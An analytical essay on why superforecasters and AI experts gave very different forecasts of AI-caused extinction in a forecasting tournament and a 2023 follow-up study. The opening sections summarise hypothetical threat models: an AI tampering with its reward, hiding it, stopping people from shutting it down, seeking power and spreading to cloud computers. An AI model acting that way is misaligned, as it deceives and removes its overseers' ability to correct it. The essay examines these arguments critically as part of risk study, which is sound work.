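Team 341's AI expert argued that an AI which tampered with its own reward would probably cause a catastrophe. The expert assumed that developers would train the AI to maximize some measure of reward. The team thought that in most plausible scenarios, tampering with the reward would be easier for the AI than earning it as intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. The AI would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by stopping them.

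An AI might also protect its reward by hiding the tampering, or by doing its job well enough that nobody looked, so "the only way" is too strong. The team's argument that the AI would need ever more computing power because its reward would become such a large number is also unconvincing, since a number with a million digits takes up less than half a megabyte. An AI trying to make its reward as safe as possible would have a better reason to keep acquiring resources, because some danger would always remain.

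The more general claim is that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost anything. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this mathematically. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to their theorems, which include one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and another by Turner and colleagues. If those challenges succeed, the claim loses its mathematical support, but it could still be true of the AI systems that companies build.

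Self-improvement is a reason to expect faster growth than in the past. Team 341 argued that an AI able to do its own research could gain intelligence and resources, then use them to gain more, until it could outwit people or break into their software. Members of team 343 added that it could spread to existing cloud computers and find more efficient algorithms, so it wouldn't have to wait for new hardware. Human researchers produced the growth of the past 78 years, and nobody knows how fast it would be with AI doing the research. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so growth could slow down by itself.

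The argument about few chances concerns what happens after a failure. Team 341 wrote that "all it takes is one careless actor" to create such an AI. If, hypothetically, 100 developers each had an independent 1% chance of making the fatal mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would make it. This assumes that nobody learns from anyone else's mistakes and that no other AI can contain the one that escapes. Members of team 337 with lower forecasts expected some AGIs to act as a check on others.

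The difference between AI and passive technologies is also a reason the record of earlier accidents might not apply to AI. Carlsmith points out that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread and can't outthink the people containing it. A commenter on Hadshar's summary similarly argued that the outside view is less useful for AI because AI forecasters lack the fairly clear reference classes that political forecasters have.

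Another commenter replied that forecasting human extinction from AI is partly political forecasting, because extinction would involve some kind of struggle that humanity loses. The commenter added that someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of wars or weapons. This is a fair point about the later steps in Carlsmith's chain, but it applies less to the earlier ones, which concern what AI systems will be like.

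Freitas-Groff thinks the causal arguments can probably be tested against historical evidence. If intelligent agents tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals are, that should be true of intelligent animals as well as AI. The evidence from animals is mixed. Humans took over much of the planet, but he knows of no other ape that has driven a species to extinction. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument can answer that its first premise is about systems able to make long-range plans for gaining power, which gorillas don't do.

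## How much of the gap in probabilities the choice of class explains

Forecasting extinction from AI by 2100 requires judging whether advanced AI will arrive in time, whether it will then kill people on a huge scale, and whether anyone will survive. Among the reference classes, missed predictions about AI concern its arrival, nuclear weapons and the megafauna concern mass death, and scattered populations concern survival. A class can explain only the part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts that arises at the step it concerns. The median forecasts give a rough idea of how large that part is.

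### From catastrophe to extinction

The chance of extinction is roughly the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. For 2100, the superforecasters' median for extinction is 18% of their median for catastrophe, while the experts' is 25% of theirs. The 7.9-fold gap on extinction therefore splits into two factors:

7.9 ≈ 5.6 × 1.4

The experts rated catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and their medians imply that a catastrophe is 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction. On a log scale, which counts doublings, the experts' extinction forecast is 2.98 doublings above the superforecasters', and their catastrophe forecast is 2.49 above. So about 84% of the gap in the extinction forecasts is already present in the catastrophe forecasts, which don't require everyone to die.

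The same calculation gives different results for the earlier dates.

| By | Gap on catastrophe | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, AI experts | Gap on extinction | Part of the extinction gap already there at catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 35-fold | 1% | 6% | 200-fold | 67% |
| 2050 | 6.8-fold | 4% | 22% | 37-fold | 53% |
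| 2100 | 5.6-fold | 18% | 25% | 7.9-fold | 84% |

For 2050, nearly half of the gap comes from the last step. The superforecasters' medians imply that only about 1 in 24 AI catastrophes would end in extinction by then, while the experts' imply more than 1 in 5. This fits the argument that hunting down survivors in deserts and on islands would take a long time, which may have mattered more for 2050 than for 2100. The logistics argument can also affect the first step, since doubts like Team 343's about nanobots are also a reason to lower a forecast of catastrophe.

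None of these percentages is exact, because medians don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 30%, and the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction at 50%, 10% and 10%. Their extinction forecasts are then 0.5%, 0.2% and 3%. Dividing the median extinction forecast (0.5%) by the median catastrophe forecast (2%) gives 25%, although two of the three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe ending in extinction at 10%.

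### If AGI arrives by 2070

In the postmortem survey, participants were asked to assume that advanced AI had arrived by 2070, which helps separate their views on whether it will arrive by then from their views on how dangerous it would be. The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of survey respondents only, as reported by Hadshar, so it differs from the medians for all tournament participants.

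| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9-fold |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6-fold |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3-fold |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3-fold |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7-fold |

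Measured in doublings, the gap between superforecasters and experts for 2100 shrinks by about a fifth when both groups assume AGI and by half when they assume transformative AI (explosive economic growth). In percentage points, the gap widens with AGI, from 1.8 to 5. The superforecasters gave 1% under both assumptions, so the difference between a fifth and a half comes entirely from the experts, who thought extinction less likely after transformative AI than after AGI. There were 23 experts, so a few people could have produced that difference.

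A fifth is probably the better estimate of how much of the gap the choice of class explains. Multiplying each group's median chance of AGI by 2070 by its median risk if AGI arrives gives 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts. Each product is about 60% of the group's overall forecast for extinction from AI, so the AGI condition covers most of the risk they forecast. The same calculation for transformative AI gives only about 17% of the superforecasters' overall forecast and 23% of the experts'. Most of the risk they forecast evidently lay in futures without explosive growth by 2070, which the transformative AI condition doesn't cover.

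Even a fifth may be too high, because the wording changed between the two sets of questions. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey's conditional questions asked only about human extinction, which participants could have read as extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, the same as their survey answer assuming AGI. Experts of all kinds gave 6%, the same as the AI experts' answer assuming AGI. On that comparison, assuming AGI changed nothing and timelines explain none of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the 6% includes specialists in other risks, but it casts doubt on Hadshar's conclusion that superforecasters more than quadruple their extinction forecasts once they assume AGI.

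The forecasts for 2200 avoid that problem, because only the date differs. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk after AGI triples between 2100 and 2200, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. Apparently the experts expected most of the danger in the first decades, and the superforecasters spread it over a much longer period. This is also a disagreement about timing, but a history of missed AI predictions has little bearing on it.

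AI's arrival accounts for about a fifth of the gap for 2100, or half if transformative AI is the right condition. The survival of scattered people accounts for about a sixth. The remaining third to two-thirds or so concerns whether advanced AI would kill people on a huge scale at all. The reference classes that bear on this question, threatening inventions and more capable species, have the least usable records.

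Some of the tournament's other forecasts fit this picture. The experts and superforecasters seem to have disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow from it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050, a modest difference. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

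### Expecting disaster in general

People who gave higher forecasts for AI risk also tended to give higher forecasts for nuclear war and biological threats, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This would be odd if the choice of class for AI were the main cause of the forecasts, because decades of hype about AI are no reason to give a lower forecast for nuclear war.

The nuclear forecasts give a rough measure of how much a general outlook might contribute. The gap between experts and superforecasters was one doubling for nuclear catastrophe and two and a half for AI catastrophe. For extinction, the nuclear gap was almost as large as the AI gap. If whatever separates specialists from superforecasters on nuclear war also separates them on AI, it could account for about 40% of the gap on AI catastrophe and nearly all of the gap on AI extinction. These figures are upper limits at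 best. The nuclear experts were few, and people may choose to study a danger because they already fear it.

Karger doesn't think the experts were more worried about everything, because they agreed with the superforecasters about asteroids and other natural causes. That agreement is good evidence that the experts didn't give high numbers across the board, but it is weaker evidence against a difference in outlook. Such a difference would have little effect on forecasts that can be based on a rate from the geological record, and much more on forecasts with little past data to draw on.

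The correlation might also reflect a real connection between the dangers. Karger notes that a person who expects AI to make biological or nuclear attacks easier should give high forecasts for all three. He thinks one can't tell from the tournament's results whether this or general optimism or pessimism explains the correlation.

### Who took part

Part of the gap could come from who was in the sample rather than from the choice of reference class. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the extreme case where every expert who had attended gave a forecast above the experts' median, that median would be at the 86th percentile of the experts who hadn't attended, so a sample without the attendees could have had a far lower median. The real effect must be smaller, because many people go to a meetup without adopting its views, and the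 42% covers all the experts, not just those who study AI.

Other kinds of selection may have narrowed the gap. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers and the exercise would be no fun. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. This didn't worry him much, because the experts' forecasts resembled those in earlier expert surveys. But the resemblance is weak evidence if those surveys also drew heavily on people who worry about AI.

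A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that a difference in personality could explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. Long forecasting exercises are unusual for almost everyone except superforecasters, so the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The commenter proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects. Until someone does this, the explanation is only a plausible guess.

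Good forecasters don't all seem to give low estimates of AI risk. Another commenter observed that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both did well in a 2023 contest, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this was a tiny and possibly biased selection. Hadshar gives Metaculus's forecasts for 2100 as 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction. The extinction forecast is much closer to the experts'. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's later check of the short-run questions, found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.

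Individual forecasts also varied far more than the eightfold gap between the medians. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants' forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Some domain experts were skeptics too, including two of the 11 people with very low forecasts whom FRI recruited for its 2023 follow-up study.

The gap probably isn't due to sampling error. A commenter pointed out that for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each group's median was only two to five times the lower end. As someone replied, such an interval measures how precisely we know the median. People can disagree widely about a risk even when that interval is narrow.

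### How people write very small numbers

Part of the gap may come from how people express very small probabilities. In FRI's survey of the public, forecasts of extinction fell once people saw some known small probabilities. The median for extinction from any cause, for example, fell from 5%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts', to one in 15 million. Someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% when answering in percentages and one in a million when answering in odds.

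The superforecasters and experts answered in the same format, so the format can explain the gap between them only if it affected the experts more. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought it probably affected both groups less than the public, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic answered that the public's estimates shifted by six orders of magnitude, so the format could affect both groups less than that and still change the gap between them. If a different format lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the ratio of experts' estimates to superforecasters' would fall by a factor of ten.

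Both groups gave 0.004% for natural causes, so they could write very small percentages when they thought a risk was very small. The experts who gave 3% for AI therefore probably thought that risk was much larger. This doesn't prove that 3% expressed their belief accurately, since forecasters could copy published rates for asteroids but not for AI.

Known probabilities can also push estimates up. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. She could use the lightning figure because she had some idea whether stings kill more people than lightning does. People don't agree on whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a lightning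 death.

### People who predicted others well

The gap is much smaller among the participants who best predicted others' forecasts. The table gives medians for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

| Outcome by 2100 | Top superforecasters (16) | Top experts (5) | Gap among top scorers | Gap among everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 1.82% | 3% | 1.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
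| AI extinction | 0.088% | 0.24% | 2.7-fold | 7.9-fold |

One interpretation is that people who understand others' reasoning end up with similar, lower forecasts. FRI suggests giving lower forecasts more weight if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on questions about the distant future.

But low forecasts might have caused the good scores. Suppose everyone assumes other people think roughly as they do. Someone who puts extinction at 0.4% will then predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, while someone who puts it at 20% will miss by nearly 20 percentage points, even if they are no worse at judging AI. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts, which fits this explanation.

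Forecasters projecting their own views onto others can't be the whole explanation, because the top superforecasters' 0.088% is well below the 0.38% they were trying to predict. If forecasters had only projected, those with views close to the median would have scored best. Something else must have lowered the top superforecasters' forecasts, perhaps the habits of a small circle of forecasters who know one another well. The expert column depends on only five people, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that better understanding would bring the groups together.

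### Tools or species

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a later survey of AI experts by Severin Field, gives more direct evidence that people who classify AI differently differ in how much they worry. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. He found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, while people in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more comparable to a species. The second group knew more about theoretical work on AI safety and worried more about catastrophe.

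The survey asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that future AIs will be tools without their own goals. It didn't ask them to choose a reference class, although their answers look like a disagreement about reference classes, and the comparison with species is Field's interpretation. Another statement in the "tool" cluster is that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so the cluster already includes some of the lack of concern it is supposed to explain.

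The average answers below, grouped by respondents' jobs, suggest that the two beliefs are only loosely correlated. The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

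Safety researchers differed from academics by about half a point on whether AI will be a tool, but by 1.7 points on whether people overstate the danger. If the concern came from beliefs about what kind of thing AI is, we might expect a larger difference on the first statement. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

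Familiarity with the arguments could also explain some of the tournament's gap, but Field's survey is a poor guide to how much. Its headline figure is that only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation, but its own table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, and 90% of the people Field contacted didn't reply. Unlike many of Field's respondents, the superforecasters had spent months reading the experts' arguments, and many still weren't persuaded.

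### Cause or justification

The choice of reference class could easily explain a gap of this size. The class of threatening inventions alone gives probabilities from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how one counts. But the available classes give such a wide range of probabilities that choosing among them could have produced almost any gap, or forecasters could have used them to justify a disagreement they already had.

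Some classes imply different forecasts for the next few years, which allows a partial test. A forecaster who extrapolates growth in computing should expect faster short-run progress than one who sees another round of hype. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third. According to Karger, it found hardly any short-run questions on which their medians differed much. He also thought that experts with different expectations about the cost of the largest training runs didn't disagree much about risk. Karger and colleagues similarly report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

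These results count against the idea that beliefs about hype and growth were the main cause of the forecasts. They fit the suggestion by Karger and colleagues that people search for confirming evidence when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong soon. The results aren't conclusive, because exponential growth can look almost flat at first, so two people who expect very different things by 2060 may agree about 2024. The test also doesn't apply to the classes that concern danger, such as nuclear weapons or the megafauna, because they imply nothing about short-run progress.

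The case that the choice of reference class affected forecasts is strongest for AGI arrival dates. McCluskey heard many superforecasters compare recent progress with earlier hype, and that comparison leads directly to a later date. But differences in expected arrival dates probably account for only about a fifth of the gap in probabilities, and forecasters had other reasons to expect AGI late.

For the rest of the gap, the choice of class probably can't be separated from the forecaster's prior outlook. To decide whether AI belongs with nuclear weapons or with the humans who spread among the megafauna, a forecaster has to judge whether AI will pursue its own goals and whether people could stop it, and those judgments largely determine the forecast. Prior outlook could also affect how forecasters interpret the same historical record. Karger would like to find out whether people think the world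 came close to a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. He thinks it possible that those who worry about AI would say yes and the skeptics would say no.

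## Why months of argument changed few forecasts

Participants spent months reading and answering each other's arguments about AI, and both the superforecasters and the AI experts ended with lower forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% before any discussion to 0.38% at the end, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%.

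### How far the forecasts moved

Whether this counts as convergence depends on the measure. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. As a ratio, it fell from 12-fold to 8-fold, or by only about a sixth on a logarithmic scale. Karger rounds both ratios to 10 and says that someone who cares only about ratios will see hardly any convergence. The groups also moved somewhat closer on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from any cause. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the original report on the tournament, describes the overall convergence as minimal.

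Both groups' medians fell, the superforecasters' by about a quarter. If the groups had persuaded each other, the superforecasters' median should have risen. The experts may have found the superforecasters' arguments convincing, but Karger also mentions news at the time suggesting that people were paying more attention to AI safety. The experts' shift is statistically significant if their forecasts are independent, which is doubtful for people who debated in teams, and Karger doesn't put much weight on the shift.

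The shift is even harder to interpret because about half of the experts left before the end. Suppose seven experts start at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 20%, so their median is 6%. If the two most worried experts leave and nobody changes their mind, the median falls to 3%. Karger thinks the experts who stayed didn't change their forecasts much, and that those who left probably wouldn't have either. But if individuals hardly moved, it becomes more likely that the median halved because some experts left, unless the 6% already excludes them.

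### The cost of the largest training runs

The superforecasters and experts still disagreed on a question about the near future, which might have been easier to settle by argument. In the final forecasts of how much developers would have spent on the largest AI training run by 2024, the median was $35 million for the superforecasters and $65 million for the experts.

Nobody knows how far the two groups moved toward each other on this question. Karger said there wasn't enough data to measure convergence on any of the short-run questions. Many participants answered these 45 questions only in the later stages, so their first and last forecasts can't be compared. He called this a flaw of the project.

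Karger expected both medians to prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. A commenter on Hadshar's summary gave a rough figure of $60 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If that is right, the experts' forecast for 2024 had nearly come true by early 2023, and the superforecasters' was already much too low. So if the experts did lower their forecast during the debate, they made it less accurate. This is only one question, though, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups performed about equally well across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

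Karger saw some people change their minds in the discussions he followed. Typically, someone would point out a key fact that another person had forgotten, and that person would agree and revise a forecast. Other arguments made no progress because the two sides disagreed about whether a published estimate should count at all. For example, an expert would cite Toby Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

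### The same facts with different weights

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, lists three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability: induction, deduction and subjective estimation. For AI, induction relies on a reference class and deduction on a theory of how AI would behave. A forecaster who distrusts long theoretical arguments will reject deduction, and one who thinks nothing in the past resembles AI will reject induction. If each rejects the other's method, they can compare only their subjective estimates, which they already disagree about.

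Two people can accept all the same facts and still make very different forecasts. In an invented example, Maria and Tom agree that a class of past technologies implies a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and that a causal model implies 10%. Maria considers history the better guide, so she gives the class 95% of the weight. Tom gives it 30%.

Maria: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

Tom: 0.30 × 0.1% + 0.70 × 10% ≈ 7.0%

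The table shows what happens to their forecasts after two different discussions.

| | Maria | Tom | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.60% | 7.03% | 6.4 | 12 |
| Both accept an argument that lowers the model's estimate to 8% | 0.50% | 5.63% | 5.1 | 11 |
| Both see evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the model is right | 0.82% | 7.80% | 7.0 | 9.5 |

In the second row, Tom has conceded a point, perhaps about how well people could defend themselves. Both forecasts fall, but the ratio between them hardly changes. The tournament's medians also both fell, though not necessarily for this reason.

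The third row treats the weights as probabilities that the class or the model is the right guide. The new evidence raises Maria's weight on the model from 5% to 7.3% and Tom's from 70% to 77.8%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 65 to 70.5 percentage points. For Maria to weight the two guides equally, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely if the model is right as if the class is. A few months of discussion are unlikely to produce evidence that strong about an event decades away.

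This is consistent with a theorem by Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes. Aumann proved that rational people must end up with the same probability if they start from the same priors and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it doesn't hold for Maria and Tom, because their different weights are part of their priors.

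If Maria thought Tom was as good as she was at choosing weights, his opinion would still give her a reason to move toward him. But in the tournament, each group had grounds for trusting its own judgment more, because the experts knew more about AI and the superforecasters had better track records. McCluskey doubted that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't, and he wondered whether most of the changes during the tournament were "the blind leading the blind".

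Maria and Tom might try to settle the weights by checking how often past causal arguments about new technologies were right. But they would first have to decide which arguments are similar enough to count, which is another reference class problem.

### Too many questions and too little discussion

McCluskey thought forecasts moved little partly because the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organizers asked each person to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as when a misaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The person he persuaded about AI and causality probably had other, similar doubts that they never got to discuss.

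McCluskey guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. He also said the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months, though most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks. Karger now thinks FRI should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

Participants also got tired. One recalled that superforecasters and experts had been working for months by the time they met, and that the rules no longer required anyone to post. This participant thought fading effort contributed to the lack of convergence, but that other reasons were stronger. Another engaged less than planned because the tournament took so much work. A third had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed people's minds, and kept wanting to set up calls instead.

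Some teams seem to have had poor discussions. One participant, whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster, said only about a third of the group joined in and one member believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be correct. One forecaster predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. But someone else found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after some participants had stopped paying attention.

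Karger, who could read every team's discussions, saw some excellent exchanges and others that were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say how common each kind was. He saw high-quality engagement from both superforecasters and experts, so it would be hard to blame either group alone for how little the forecasts changed.

### Loyalty and rewards

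One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Superforecasters and experts worked separately in the first team stage, which gave each group time to settle on a shared position before meeting the other. FRI then put them on the same teams, which should have weakened any group loyalty, but many of the superforecasters already knew one another. No one has tested this explanation directly.

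The rewards gave participants little reason to change their own forecasts. They could win prizes for persuading teammates but got none for changing their minds. An expert who understood the superforecasters well enough to predict their median could earn money for doing so and still put the risk of extinction at 20%.

But the rewards gave nobody a reason to keep a forecast either, because there was no penalty for changing it. They can explain why few forecasts changed only if something else made people want to keep theirs.

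### Looking for confirmation

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, especially when they faced little risk of embarrassment. It would be puzzling if they were Bayesian agents who carefully weighed each clue about the distant future. Someone who gives a bad forecast for 2024 may have to admit it two years after making it, but most participants won't live to find out how their forecasts for 2100 turned out.

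The tournament's designers had anticipated this difficulty. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues wrote that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

As evidence, the article cites the worried participants' extreme long-range forecasts and their overestimates of other people's forecasts. We would expect both if people are freer to believe what they like when nobody can check. But unbiased people who expect exponential growth would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and people may overestimate others' forecasts because they assume others think as they do.

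This evidence also covers only people who worried about AI, but the explanation has to cover the skeptics too, since they didn't move any closer to the experts.

We can't tell from the lack of movement whether people were biased or were unbiased but had different priors. Maria and Tom stayed far apart even though they are perfect Bayesians. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament, later said that seeing the results hardly affected this forecast. That could reflect bias, or a reasonable judgment that the other forecasters knew nothing new. A better test would be to ask people to rate an argument's strength before telling them which side it supports.

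The two groups agreed about natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids, even though those forecasts ran to 2100, as the AI forecasts did. A long wait for feedback therefore can't be enough to cause disagreement. If Karger and colleagues are right, the wait probably matters most when there is also no clear base rate to constrain forecasts.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI's follow-up study in April and May 2023 avoided many of the tournament's limitations. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why they disagree. Its 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants discussed a single topic, with moderators, in writing and on video calls. Members of the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had referred the concerned participants.

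The participants forecast existential catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The next table compares the changes in their forecasts with those in the tournament.

| Median forecast for 2100 | At the start | At the end |
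| --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament: superforecasters, extinction | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Tournament: AI experts, extinction | 6% | 3% |
| Follow-up: skeptics, existential catastrophe | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Follow-up: concerned group, existential catastrophe | 25% | 20% |

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The debate can therefore explain at most part of the fall in the group's median from 25% to 20%.

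FRI used the study to examine four possible explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations and deeper differences in worldview.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement kept the disagreement going. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys.

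This makes it unlikely that forecasts stayed apart in the tournament mainly because participants paid too little attention or discussed the questions poorly. But FRI recruited these participants because they disagreed so strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than typical forecasters. Karger was right when he told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on it, but nobody has tested this.

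### Events that might settle the matter by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change their forecasts. They focused mostly on questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

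According to Karger, the skeptics thought there was about a 1% chance that testers would find such abilities by 2030. If testers did find them, the skeptics' median forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but that would close less than one percentage point of a gap of more than 20.

Part of the reason for the small number is mathematical. A person's possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, have to average out to the current forecast. FRI gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The participant would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

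0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Suppose that a skeptic also gives the crux a 20% chance. The skeptic's possible forecasts also average out to their current one, so the average gap between the two people after the answer equals the gap before it, as long as the concerned participant's forecast stays higher in both cases. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two disagree about how likely it is, or if the skeptic might end up with the higher forecast. People who expect much the same things by 2030 will therefore struggle to find a good crux, however open-minded they are. FRI makes the related point that if one question could be expected to resolve most of a large disagreement, people would already disagree less.

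The participants thought their views could change. The imaginary person in FRI's example would lower their forecast from 25% to 6.2% if they got the right news. For at least half the people in each group, the answer to some question would be at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle telling them whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

But evidence that would change one group's views would often not change the other's. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Some of the most popular debate topics, including AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress on many abilities, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

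### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. FRI asked them how likely AI was to cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years. These included extinction, a 50% fall in population, and average self-reported well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

Timing may not be the groups' only disagreement. If the skeptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe by then. Some of that difference must come from the wider range of outcomes the 30% covers, including a miserable world of several billion people, which wouldn't count as existential catastrophe. The rest could be because the skeptics expect the danger to start late.

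FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Yet the skeptics were 90% confident that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so they seem to have expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after that. FRI says this expected delay needs more research. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. One reader found it unclear whether "displaced" would cover people who willingly follow the advice of AI systems that represent their interests.

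The other long-term disagreements were about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The tournament's teams argued over the same questions.

### Slow change and extinct mammals

The follow-up study also provides the most direct evidence that the two sides used different reference classes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

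The skeptics and the concerned group both generalized from the past, so their disagreement was not between an outside view and an inside view. Each group could accept the other's facts. A skeptic can agree that humans probably wiped out many large mammals, and a concerned participant can agree that most change is slow. They disagreed about which of these facts is the better guide to AI, much as Maria and Tom did.

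The two groups also differed over how far to trust theory. The concerned group was more willing to give weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful for forecasting. The skeptics would change their minds if real AI systems showed dangerous abilities that confirmed the theory, so the disagreement could end, but only after someone has built those systems.

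FRI bases this account on what people said in discussion, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in forecasts. FRI also noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and would like to study whether personality affects views on AI risk.

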